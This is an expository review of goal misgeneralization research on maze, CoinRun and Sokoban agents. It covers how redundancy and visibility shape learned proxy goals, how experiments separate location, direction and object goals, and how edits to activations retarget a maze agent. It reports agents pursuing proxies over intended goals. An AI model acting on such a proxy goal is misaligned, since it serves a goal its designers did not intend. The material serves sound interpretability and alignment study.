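The clearest experiment on why an agent learns one of two goals that fit its training equally well uses two objects. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game Cheese on a Dish, the agent earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which in most training levels lies in the same square as a dish. The input has one channel for the cheese and one or more identical channels for the dish. With one channel each, the two objects differ only in the reward. The researchers used six dish channels in their main experiments to encourage agents to follow the dish, and then varied the number.

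With one dish channel, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels were fairly good at going for the cheese, even when few training levels separated the two objects. With more channels, they were significantly more likely to chase the dish. Redundancy alone caused this change, because the extra channels contained no new information.

A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose the agent scores each square with a weighted sum of seven inputs, one for the cheese and six for the dish, and every weight starts at zero. While the cheese and dish share a square, all seven inputs are on together, so training changes their weights equally. If that square's score has to reach 1, each weight ends up at 1/7. When the cheese and dish are on separate squares, the dish's square scores 6/7 and the cheese's scores only 1/7. A deep network is far more complicated, but the same imbalance can arise wherever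 one cue feeds more inputs than another.

Even with six channels, the dish attracted the agent less than the corner did, and overcoming the corner's attraction took about ten times as many distinguishing levels. The corner has no channel of its own, so something else must attract the agent to it. The comparison is rough because touching the dish ends the episode, while an agent that visits the corner can still go on to the cheese. Following the dish is therefore the worse mistake, and probably the easier one to train away.

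Redundancy might also help explain why the CoinRun critic responded to the end wall and not the coin. The wall is larger than the coin, so it affects more cells. Langosco and colleagues did not vary the size of either, so this is a conjecture.

### Explanations after the fact

Any goal can easily be called "simpler" once an agent has learned it. If the CoinRun agents had pursued the coin, we could have said that a coin is simpler to recognise than the end of a level. One of the reasons Langosco and colleagues give is that some features are "more favored by the inductive biases of the model", which is close to saying that agents learn whatever they are inclined to learn.

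In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding runs in which it got stuck or had to pass through the line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This could be explained by calling colour simpler than shape, since a single pixel shows colour and a shape takes several, but a measure of simplicity chosen after seeing the result does not predict anything. They leave open which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

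An explanation is predictive if someone can change the supposed cause before training and say which way the agent's behaviour will change. The redundancy explanation passes this test, at least for two objects in a grid. The explanation based on access to position passes it in image classification but has not yet been tested this way in a maze. Policy confounding correctly predicts that more varied experience usually helps, but only where the policy itself creates the misleading cue. No one has yet used density or parameter counts to make a comparable prediction for CoinRun or the maze.

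Enlarging the coin in CoinRun would help distinguish two of these explanations. A larger coin affects more cells, so the redundancy explanation predicts that more agents would learn to pursue it. The rule "go to the coin" would be about as complicated as before, so the goal-complexity explanation predicts little change.

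## Experiments that separate location, direction and object identity

A level can reveal which of two goals an agent has only if the goals call for different moves there.

### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this precisely. Let *θ* be a level, π a policy, *R* the reward function for the intended goal and *P* the reward function for a proxy goal. *V*(π, *θ*, *R*) is the discounted reward that the policy can expect on that level when *R* determines the reward. The level is non-distinguishing if

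argmax *V*(π, *θ*, *P*) ⊆ argmax *V*(π, *θ*, *R*),

where each argmax is the set of policies with the highest value. In words, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy goal as well as possible.

For a constant *C* of zero or more, the level is *C*-distinguishing if

argmax *V*(π, *θ*, *P*) ⊈ {π : *V*(π, *θ*, *R*) ≥ max *V*(π′, *θ*, *R*) − *C*}.

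This means at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than *C* below the best possible score on the intended goal. When *C* is zero, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. When *C* is larger, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there lowers the score on the intended goal, but by no more than *C*.

The full name of the second category is "possibly" distinguishing because one bad policy is enough for a level to qualify. If the cheese blocks the only route to the corner, no policy can reach the corner, because touching the cheese ends the episode. All policies are then equally good for the proxy goal, including one that stands still, so the level counts as distinguishing. Yet a real agent heading for the corner would walk into the cheese and earn the full reward. The definition is suitable for identifying levels where training could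 correct an agent. To diagnose an agent's goal from its behaviour, an experimenter needs the stricter condition that nothing the agent might do in pursuit of one goal also looks like pursuit of the other.

### Three goals in one room

A hypothetical example uses an open room seven squares wide and five high, with columns and rows numbered from 0 at the bottom left. In training, the cheese is always at (4, 2) and the mouse always starts to its left in the same row. A mouse that seeks the square (4, 2), one that just goes right and one that seeks cheese all make the same moves in training. The table shows the first move each would make on three test levels.

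| Test level | Mouse | Cheese | Location proxy | Directional proxy | Object-identity goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | right | right | up |
| B | (5, 2) | (5, 4) | left | right | up |
| C | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | up | right | left |

Level A shows whether the mouse goes for the cheese, but if the mouse goes right, it could be following either the location proxy or the directional proxy. Levels B and C separate all three goals because the mouse starts beyond or below the cheese's old square. Using both levels is safer than using one because a mouse that picks among the four moves at random would match the location proxy on both only one time in 16.

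The first move can also be more informative than the score. On level A the cheese is two steps away, so with a discount of 0.99 per step after the first, the best possible score is 0.99. A mouse that goes to (4, 2) and stays there scores zero, but one that goes there first and then comes back for the cheese arrives on its eighth step and scores 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, which is only 0.06 below the best possible score.

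### What each change can separate

The same reasoning applies to other ways of changing a level.

| Change to the level | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Move the object | An object-identity goal from location and directional proxies | Place or direction |
| Remove the object | A goal that depends on seeing the object from one that does not | Place or direction |
| Move the end wall | A fixed spot on the map from the wall as a landmark | Wall or direction, unless the agent can pass through the wall |
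| Move the agent's start | A direction or memorised route from a place | Place or object, if the object stays put |
| Mirror or rotate the whole map | A fixed direction on the screen from a goal that turns with the map | Place or object, since both turn with the map |
| Shift the maze within the picture | A place in the maze from a place on the screen | Place in the maze or object, unless the object also moves |
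| Add a second object | The features of an object that attract the agent | Whether the attraction depends on place |
| Pair the object with a movable marker | The object from the marker | Which feature of the marker attracts the agent |

The CoinRun experiment with the permeable wall belongs in the third row, and the cheese and dish experiment belongs in the last. Researchers have tested a language-model agent on mirrored and rotated grids.

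All these changes make a level less familiar, so an agent may fail because it can no longer navigate the level. Researchers can test for this with a control level that has the same change but no conflict between the goals. For example, if they shift the maze and leave the cheese in its usual corner, an agent that reaches the cheese can still navigate. If that agent then fails to reach the cheese when it is elsewhere in the shifted maze, the failure is better evidence about its goal.

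An agent that relies on seeing an object should no longer know where to go once the object is removed. Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of 100 mazes and calculated how likely the mouse was to go straight to each square. Squares farther from the path to the top-right corner tended to have lower probabilities. The mouse therefore doesn't need to see cheese to tend to go that way, but this test can't show whether it is heading for the corner or just going up and right.

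The agent may also have a goal the experimenter did not list. Mini and colleagues expected the mouse to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top right, so at first they dismissed runs that ended in neither place as exceptions. They later called this a mistake. They also give a pair of mazes in which the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the top right, but doesn't detour two squares for cheese farther from that corner. A pure location proxy doesn't predict the first result, and a pure object-identity goal doesn't predict the second. Testing only one of the two mazes would have suggested a simpler goal than the agent has.

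### Yellow lines and yellow gems

Another approach is to remove place as a cue during training. If the rewarded object appears at a random spot in every training maze, no fixed place or direction predicts the reward, so experimenters can focus on testing which features of the object the agent has learned.

Langosco and colleagues did this in the maze with the yellow line, where the agent later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 runs. With that many runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 94%.

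This counts as goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but not if the designer wanted it to collect yellow things. The training levels are equally consistent with both goals.

The two objects also differed in how well the agent could see them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the game's picture to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent receives made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for colour could therefore have come from the gem being visible more often. The gem and the line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

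They built a simpler version of the game to remove these differences. All mazes were 5 by 5, with no padding and no dead ends, and the objects had pure colours and stayed visible after shrinking. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels.

They measured skill by episode length, separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took 96. To measure preference, they used an invisible object as a baseline, as in the CoinRun experiment. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

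Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. An agent that generalises by colour should choose the yellow gem in both tests, and one that generalises by shape should choose the line in both.

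This happens because the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to detect a yellow line through either grid, and training favours neither. If an agent relies on the green grid and the background is black, it cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to be pursuing colour. A green line is as bright in that grid as a yellow gem, so the same agent may choose between them by shape and appear to be pursuing shape.

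Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this account by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred one as the other. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the account predicts. The preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line, so colour grids explain much of the behaviour but not all. One agent preferred the green line most, then the red line, then the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape as well.

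In a further experiment, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and looked for unusual ones. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 98% chance of missing a type that occurs once in 500. The corner-seeking maze agents may also have rare exceptions, since agreement among a few seeds shows only what usually happens.

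### Preferences among 24 objects

An agent's preference between two objects might be specific to that pair. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent's choices across many pairs were consistent with one another. They trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes, with a new maze for every episode, to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The main analysis covered 108 agents, of which 12 trained on one goal each and 96 trained on one goal and then a second.

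Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

To test for coherence, they gave each object a single score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

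1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second and the second over the third 73% of the time each, and the first over the third 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent whose preferences were circular. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

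Training had not rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so such consistency is good evidence that an agent's choices reflect stable preferences. But the test gives each object a single score regardless of its position and combines 100 episodes per pair, so it could miss an effect of position like the one in Mini and colleagues' agent, which valued the same cheese more when it was near the top right. Repeating the test with the objects in controlled positions, and fitting a separate score for each combination of object and region, would show whether position matters.

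Shape affected these agents' choices more than colour did, which is the opposite of what the yellow-gem result suggests. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. The disagreement may come from visibility, because Brown and Young's images were 128 pixels wide, while the lines in the original experiment often vanished at a width of 64 pixels. It could also come from the particular colours used, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents behaved quite differently depending on whether the line was red or green. Neither result supports a general rule that agents prefer colour to shape, or the reverse.

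Agents also remained attracted to features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the second goal's new features. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would value red more and rings less than if its first goal had not been red. Reversing the order of the two goals could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

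If places work the same way, an agent that first learned to go to a corner would still tend to go there after further training with the cheese elsewhere, and its latest training levels would be a poor guide to its goal. This is a prediction, because Brown and Young studied colours and shapes rather than places.

### Which corner?

Every maze in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game is 13 by 13 and has no padding, so the corner of the maze is always at the same place in the picture. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes have no padding either. But in Langosco and colleagues' padded mazes, the agent could be seeking the corner of the maze or the corner of the screen.

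The training levels partly settle this. The cheese was at the top right of the maze, so its position on the screen changed with the size of the maze. An agent that sought one fixed patch of pixels would have missed the cheese in many mazes. But an agent drawn towards the screen's corner would go as far up and right as the walls allowed, which would usually take it to the maze's corner too. Testing on more mazes of different sizes would therefore not distinguish the goal of reaching the screen's corner from that of reaching the maze's corner.

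Turner reports that the mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when the farthest square it can reach in that direction is closer to the maze's actual top-right corner. Opening a path to that corner made the mouse much more likely to go that way. The attraction therefore depends on more than which reachable square is farthest to the top right. However, the new path ends closer to both the corner of the maze and the corner of the screen, so the result is consistent with attraction to either one.

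A second observation also suggests that the network represents positions relative to the screen. Turner recorded how the network's activations changed when such a path opened in one maze, and added that difference to its activations in other mazes. When the difference came from a small maze and was added in a larger one, the mouse went to the centre of the larger maze instead of its top right. The small maze was 3 by 3, according to Mini and colleagues. If the padding surrounds it evenly, it occupies the middle of the screen, and its top-right corner is next to the screen's centre. The added activations would then have represented a position on the screen rather than the top right of a maze. This is one example with artificial activations, so it is better evidence about how the network represents places than about where the unedited agent is trying to go.

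A direct test would shift the maze within the picture. Suppose the whole room from the worked example moves two columns right and one row up on the screen. In the room's own coordinates, the mouse starts at (4, 1) and the cheese is at (4, 0). The pixels that used to show the cheese now show the room's square (2, 1). A mouse that seeks the cheese's old place in the room goes up, one that seeks its old pixels goes left, one that has learned a direction goes right, and one that seeks the cheese itself goes down.

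Procgen's padding allows a similar test. A researcher could draw the same small maze in different parts of the 25 by 25 grid, keeping the mouse and cheese on the same squares of the maze. If the mouse seeks the maze's own corner and copes with the shift, its choices should stay the same. If its choices change with the maze's distance from the corner of the screen, the screen is part of the frame in which it represents its goal.

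## How the maze network represents the position of the cheese

Shifting a maze within the picture tests a goal's reference frame through the agent's behavior. Mini and colleagues also searched the network trained with the 5 by 5 cheese region for activations that change when the cheese moves.

### From pixels to a coarser grid

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It chooses between moving in one of four directions and staying put. About midway through the network, two pooling steps have reduced the 64 by 64 pixel image to a 16 by 16 grid. The layer that Mini and colleagues analysed has 128 channels of this size, or 32,768 activations.

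The game grid is 25 squares wide, so a square takes up 64 / 25 = 2.56 pixels, while a cell of a channel covers 64 / 16 = 4 pixels. Each cell is therefore about 1.56 squares wide. To find the cell for a square, multiply the position of the square's centre by 16 / 25, or 0.64. If the cheese is in column 20 and row 5, counting from 0 at the bottom left, this gives

(20.5 × 0.64, 5.5 × 0.64) = (13.12, 3.52)

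and the cheese falls in cell (13, 3). The match is uneven. Columns 0 and 1 share a cell, column 2 has one to itself, and the centre of column 12 lies exactly on the border between two cells. A whole 3 by 3 maze is less than two cells across.

A cell also depends on more of the picture than the 4 pixels it covers, because each convolution mixes in values from neighbouring cells. With the 3 by 3 filters and pooling windows usual in this design, a cell at this depth depends on a patch 45 pixels wide, or nearly 18 squares. Nearby walls can therefore influence a cell that responds to cheese, but cheese in one corner of the picture can't affect the cells in the opposite corner.

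### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

In a topographic code, the position of an active unit indicates the position of what it represents, and neighbouring units represent neighbouring positions. A network could instead encode the cheese's column in the activation of one unit and its row in the activation of another. Convolution favours a topographic code because it applies the same cheese-detecting filter across the whole maze, so the same response appears in whichever cell corresponds to the cheese's position.

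Peli Grietzer found the first such channel, number 55, while looking through the channels that changed when the team removed the cheese from a maze. Mini and colleagues describe its activations as positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's pursuit of cheese weakened slightly but reliably, with no other visible effect.

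The team then looked through all 128 channels and found 11 whose positive activations moved with the cheese. They chose these by eye, so they could have missed a channel that encodes the position less visibly, such as one that does so only in combination with another channel.

### Swapping activations between mazes

A channel that lights up at the cheese might also carry other information, or the rest of the network might ignore it. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling, which means replacing some activations with those from another input. If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's position, it should not matter which maze their activations come from, as long as the cheese is in the same place. The test has four steps:

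1. Run the network on a second maze with different walls and store the activations of the 11 channels, which are 2,816 numbers.
2. Run the network on the original maze up to the same layer.
3. Replace the 11 channels with the stored ones and keep the other 117 as they are.
4. Let the remaining layers compute the action probabilities, and compare these with the original ones.

Mini and colleagues did this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The most probable move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the second maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

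Even a perfect set of cheese channels would not produce 100% in the first condition. The new position may be on the same path as the old one, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway. The mouse also sometimes ignores cheese, and it sometimes ignored the substituted positions too. In the published examples, activations from a maze with cheese near the top right drew the mouse to that spot, while activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right usually sent it to the top-right corner. The other 117 channels may still carry the cheese's real position.

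The 11% shows that the channels affect behaviour through something besides the cheese's position, though only weakly. Nearby walls are an obvious candidate, because each cell depends on a large part of the picture. Running the same test on randomly chosen channels would show how much of the 11% is due to mixing activations from two mazes.

A second version of the test did include such a comparison. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured how much the action probabilities changed at every open square, then averaged the changes.

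| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But the difference was small, and the 0.88% figure is a problem for the hypothesis. It should be close to zero if these channels carried only the cheese's position, but it is higher than the figure for channels the researchers had made no prediction about. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, considered the results somewhat weaker than the hypothesis implied.

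Mini and colleagues suggest two reasons. They may have picked channels that affect the mouse's actions more than most, so any disturbance to them has a larger effect. Replacing channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while replacing channel 52, chosen at random, changed them by 0.06% both times. The average also weights all squares equally. Hundreds of squares may show no change because they are in corridors, where there is only one sensible way forward, and averaging over them can hide a large change at the one square where the mouse has to choose. One reader proposed weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it.

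The 40% and 11% figures are better evidence because they come from squares where the mouse has a real choice. Together, the two tests make it likely that the 11 channels affect behaviour mainly by representing the cheese's position, but they do not rule out other functions.

### Screen, maze or mouse

The active cells lie where the cheese is in the picture, so the code is screen-fixed. An agent-centred code would have to change whenever the mouse moved. The second resampling test also provides some evidence against an agent-centred code, because the researchers recorded the second maze's activations once and used them for every position of the mouse in the original maze. If the channels had encoded the cheese's position relative to the mouse, those activations would have been wrong for almost every position.

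The camera doesn't move, so finding out whether the network represents the cheese's position on the screen or its position in the maze requires comparing mazes with different padding. Mini and colleagues matched the cheese by its absolute position in the image, and they converted cells to squares by scaling to the full 25 by 25 grid rather than to the size of the maze. Both choices assume that the network represents position on the screen, and their results are consistent with that assumption.

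A code of this kind may help explain why the mouse goes for cheese more readily near the top right, which one reader found surprising in a convolutional network. Training could adjust the dense layer's weights for cheese only at positions where cheese appeared. If the padding surrounds small mazes evenly, the cheese in this network's training mazes was never to the left of column 10 or below row 10. So although the channels can mark cheese at the bottom left, the later layers would not have been trained to respond to it there. This conjecture could be tested by training a network on the same small mazes drawn in other parts of the grid.

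### Coins in CoinRun

Jacob Hilton and colleagues had found similar features in a CoinRun network three years earlier, in *Understanding RL Vision*. They grouped the channels of the network's third convolutional layer into a small number of features, most of which corresponded closely to a single channel. Some responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

To check that the network used these features, they edited its weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The maze network is similarly redundant, since moving the cheese influences the mouse more than editing all 11 channels does.

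The code is screen-fixed in both Maze and CoinRun. In Maze, it amounts to a position on the map. In CoinRun, the camera keeps the agent at the centre of the image, so the position of an active cell in the coin feature indicates the coin's distance and direction from the agent.

The CoinRun network also shows that an agent can represent an object clearly without pursuing it. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the published network on levels with the coin moved. The network ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, as did the agents they had trained themselves.

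jbkjr and Langosco then applied the earlier analysis to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and the features that responded to coins now also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. Hilton replied that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels used the Procgen version, which lacks the speed indicator in the corner. The images were therefore less familiar to the network than they had realised. Hilton also pointed out that the experiment did not distinguish between the coin feature responding less in the altered levels and the feature responding as before but having less influence on the critic.

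### Sokoban and a language model

Researchers have since found topographic codes in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the network's internal grids have the same 8 by 8 layout as the board. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations, to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Probes that read only the activations at the square itself did nearly as well as probes that read the surrounding 3 by 3 patch, so the information about a square is concentrated in the corresponding cell.

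In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) labelled all 96 channels of a similar network by hand. Eight mark the positions of objects, mostly the targets. Another 59 hold the future routes of the boxes and the agent, and they could not interpret 21. Erasing what the route channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The smaller drop does not mean that the target channels are unimportant, because the network can work out the targets' positions again from the current image but cannot recover a half-finished plan that way.

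Networks can also represent goal positions in other ways. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a text-based grid world. Their probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, but the model encoded this map non-linearly rather than as high activation in one cell of a grid. The topographic code in the game-playing networks therefore probably reflects their convolutional design more than anything about goals.

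Probes also show only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing the channels for the agent's movement made the agent take an alternative action they had chosen in 53.2% of cases. Edits based on probes succeeded in 20.7% of cases, and the probes had also picked up channels that only correlated with the plan.

### Whether the corner needs a representation

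Mini and colleagues identified no comparable channels for the top-right corner. This is weak evidence that none exist, because they found the cheese channels by moving the cheese and could not move the corner of the picture. Comparing mazes of different sizes would be one way to look for a channel that marks the maze's own corner.

The network may not need activations that represent the corner of the screen, because the corner never moves and training can build a tendency to go there into the weights. The activations do have to carry the cheese's position, which changes from maze to maze. In the simplest case, the weights contain only a constant preference for "up" and "right", and no activation represents a destination. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) suggested something similar in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper on goal misgeneralization.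 They called the corner and "move right" action-space proxies, because both are simple to state in terms of the agent's actions. They assumed only that describing an agent as having a goal helps to predict what it does, not that the agent represents the goal explicitly.

A constant preference for one direction is enough for CoinRun but not for the maze, where the only path to the corner may start by going left or down. As a reader of jbkjr and Langosco remarked, getting to the corner seems much more complex than always moving right. The walls differ in every maze, so the network has to work out from them which way leads to the top right and represent the result in its activations, though the destination itself could still be stored in the weights.

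Adding the change in activations from opening a path to the top right made the mouse more likely to go there, but Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go. This fits this division, because if the weights supply much of the attraction, it would remain after the subtraction. Redundant representations elsewhere in the network could also produce this result. If other activations represent the top right corner, finding and editing them should move the mouse's destination, but if the attraction is in the weights, there is no stored position to move.

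## Redirecting the maze agent by editing its activations

The cheese channels encode a position, so changing that position should change where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues tested this by writing a new target into the network's activations while leaving its weights unchanged. Changing an agent's destination this way is called retargeting.

### One activation in channel 55

The simplest edit changes a single activation. The researchers pick a target square, find the matching cell in channel 55, and set that cell to +5.5 at every step. The other 32,767 activations in the layer keep their values, and the later layers compute the action probabilities as usual.

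The mouse often walks to the target and ignores the real cheese. The edit works most reliably for targets towards the top right and fails for some elsewhere. Real cheese also attracts the mouse less reliably away from the top right, which makes sense if the later layers respond to the edited cell as they do to cheese.

The edit uses a value of +5.5, roughly nine times the 0.6 or so that real cheese usually produces in this channel. The researchers chose +5.5 by trying different values in one maze. Editing all 11 cheese-tracking channels at once worked slightly better than editing this one, even with a much smaller value of +1.0.

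### How likely the mouse is to reach a square

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path from the start to the target. If the path has *n* moves with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it equals

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose the target is three moves away and the agent makes those moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its chance of going straight there is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the normalized path probability is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable. If every move has a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9 whether the path has 3 moves or 30, although the chance of making all 30 moves correctly is 4%.

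The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted each open square in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. They conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find, which is plausible because real cheese changes every channel that responds to it.

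On a 20-move path with a score of 0.647, the mouse has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of going straight to the target. With a score of 0.695, the chance is about 1 in 1,400, so a small increase in the score can make a direct route four times as likely. The mouse may also reach the target after a few wrong moves, which the score does not count. An average score of 0.647 therefore does not mean that the mouse reaches 64.7% of its targets.

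The score can also be high when the mouse usually fails at the one square where it has to choose. Suppose 19 of the 20 moves are along corridors and each have a probability of 0.95, but the correct turn at the fork has a probability of 0.05. The mouse then takes the wrong path 95% of the time, yet the normalized path probability is 0.82. The score is therefore better for comparing edits on the same squares than for estimating how often an edit succeeds.

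The scores fall as the target gets farther from the route between the mouse's start and the top-right corner. The unedited mouse is also less likely to go to squares far from that route, so the researchers divided each edited score by the unedited one. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edits help throughout, but they do not cancel the mouse's tendency to take its usual route.

The scores also fall as mazes get larger, whereas Turner reports that the mouse tends to be harder to retarget in smaller mazes. Both can be true because most squares in a small maze are near the usual route. Their scores may therefore be high before any edit, which leaves little for the edit to change.

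### The cheese vector

The second kind of edit uses steering vectors, which are differences between the activations of two forward passes. Let *A*(*m*, *c*, *x*) be the activations of the layer for maze *m*, with the cheese at *c* and the mouse at *x*. The cheese vector is

*V*(cheese) = *A*(*m*, *c*, start) − *A*(*m*, no cheese, start).

The researchers compute it once for a maze, with the mouse on its starting square, and then use it wherever the mouse goes:

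*A*′(*m*, *c*, *x*) = *A*(*m*, *c*, *x*) + α × *V*(cheese).

Subtracting the vector (α = −1) reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 in 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's moves incoherent, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

On the starting square the result is guaranteed, because subtracting the vector there leaves exactly the activations the network would have had without cheese. Turner points out that this equality no longer holds in general once the mouse moves, so the edit's effect on later moves is not guaranteed in the same way.

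The equality still holds for many cells because each cell depends on a patch of the picture only about 18 squares wide. Subtraction can differ from removing the cheese only in cells whose patch includes both the cheese and either the mouse or its starting square. In a large maze where the cheese is far from the mouse and its starting square, subtraction and removal give identical results. Part of the vector's success therefore comes from convolution and would occur whatever the network had learned about cheese.

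In most of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse behaves the same whether they subtract the vector or hide the cheese. In a few, it behaves differently, so the vector must also do something else.

Adding the cheese vector (α = +1) has almost no effect on the mouse's choices. This counts against the team's first idea that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. Peli Grietzer suggested that it marks cheese at a particular location. On this account, subtracting the vector erases the mark, while adding it strengthens a mark that is already there.

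Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the same subtraction would work on at least 7 of the 14 networks trained with other cheese regions. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the result for the 2 by 2 region was ambiguous because that network rarely did so.

### The top-right vector

The top-right vector comes from two mazes that differ by one corridor. In the original maze *m*, walls block the way to the extreme top-right corner. In the altered maze *m*′, a path leads there. The mouse and the cheese are in the same places in both, and

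*V*(top right) = *A*(*m*′, *c*, start) − *A*(*m*, *c*, start).

This description follows Turner's. The formula in Mini and colleagues' main text has the opposite sign and uses one maze with the cheese removed, but in their appendix they subtract in the order given here.

Adding the vector draws the mouse to the top right. In one maze, the unedited mouse settled well below the corner, and the edited mouse went all the way up. In that maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the full vector had a strong one, but adding five times the vector had little more effect than the full vector. At 20 times, the mouse became more likely to go down or left at every square.

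Subtracting the vector does not make the mouse less likely to go to the top right. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how high a priority the corner is, and that adding the vector raises that priority. If so, subtracting the vector should lower it. The attraction might survive subtraction because much of it is in the weights or in other activations.

Another possibility is that the vector mostly represents the open corridor. On the starting square, adding it produces exactly the activations of the maze with the corridor, so the mouse should act as if the path were open. Subtracting it from the original maze would represent a wall where there is already a wall. The asymmetry would then have the same explanation as the cheese vector's, which is that an edit matters only when it changes what the activations represent about the maze. This could be tested by opening a corridor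 to another corner and computing a vector from it in the same way. If that vector does not draw the mouse to that corner, the top-right vector probably depends on an attraction specific to the top right.

Results from a different kind of network complicate this explanation. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers, the type used in language models, to solve mazes written as text. They found internal features that each represented an opening between two neighbouring squares. Switching a feature on, so that the network treated a wall as an opening, worked better than switching one off.

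Adding an opening worked better than removing one, as with the top-right vector. But switching off a feature for a real opening does change what the activations indicate, so it should have worked just as well. Other activations may have preserved the information that the opening was there. In one of the two transformers, the removals failed because the mazes had more openings than it could handle even without an edit.

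Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and they were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other. Convolution may again be part of the reason. The cheese vector is nonzero only in cells whose patch includes the cheese, and the top-right vector is nonzero only in cells whose patch includes the new corridor. When the cheese and the corridor are far apart, the vectors mostly change different cells.

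### Transfer between mazes

A cheese vector from one maze also works in a maze with different walls, as long as the cheese's position in the picture is within about two squares of where it was in the first maze. If the cheese is farther away, the vector usually has no effect.

These results suggest that the vector encodes the cheese's position on the screen. If it represented a general interest in cheese, it would work wherever the cheese was, but some transfers fail. If it encoded the cheese's position relative to the mouse, it would stop working once the mouse left its starting square, but the researchers use the same vector for the whole run. A screen-fixed code predicts both the successful transfers and the failures. It also explains the tolerance of two squares, because a cell is wider than a square and a piece of cheese also affects the neighbouring cells.

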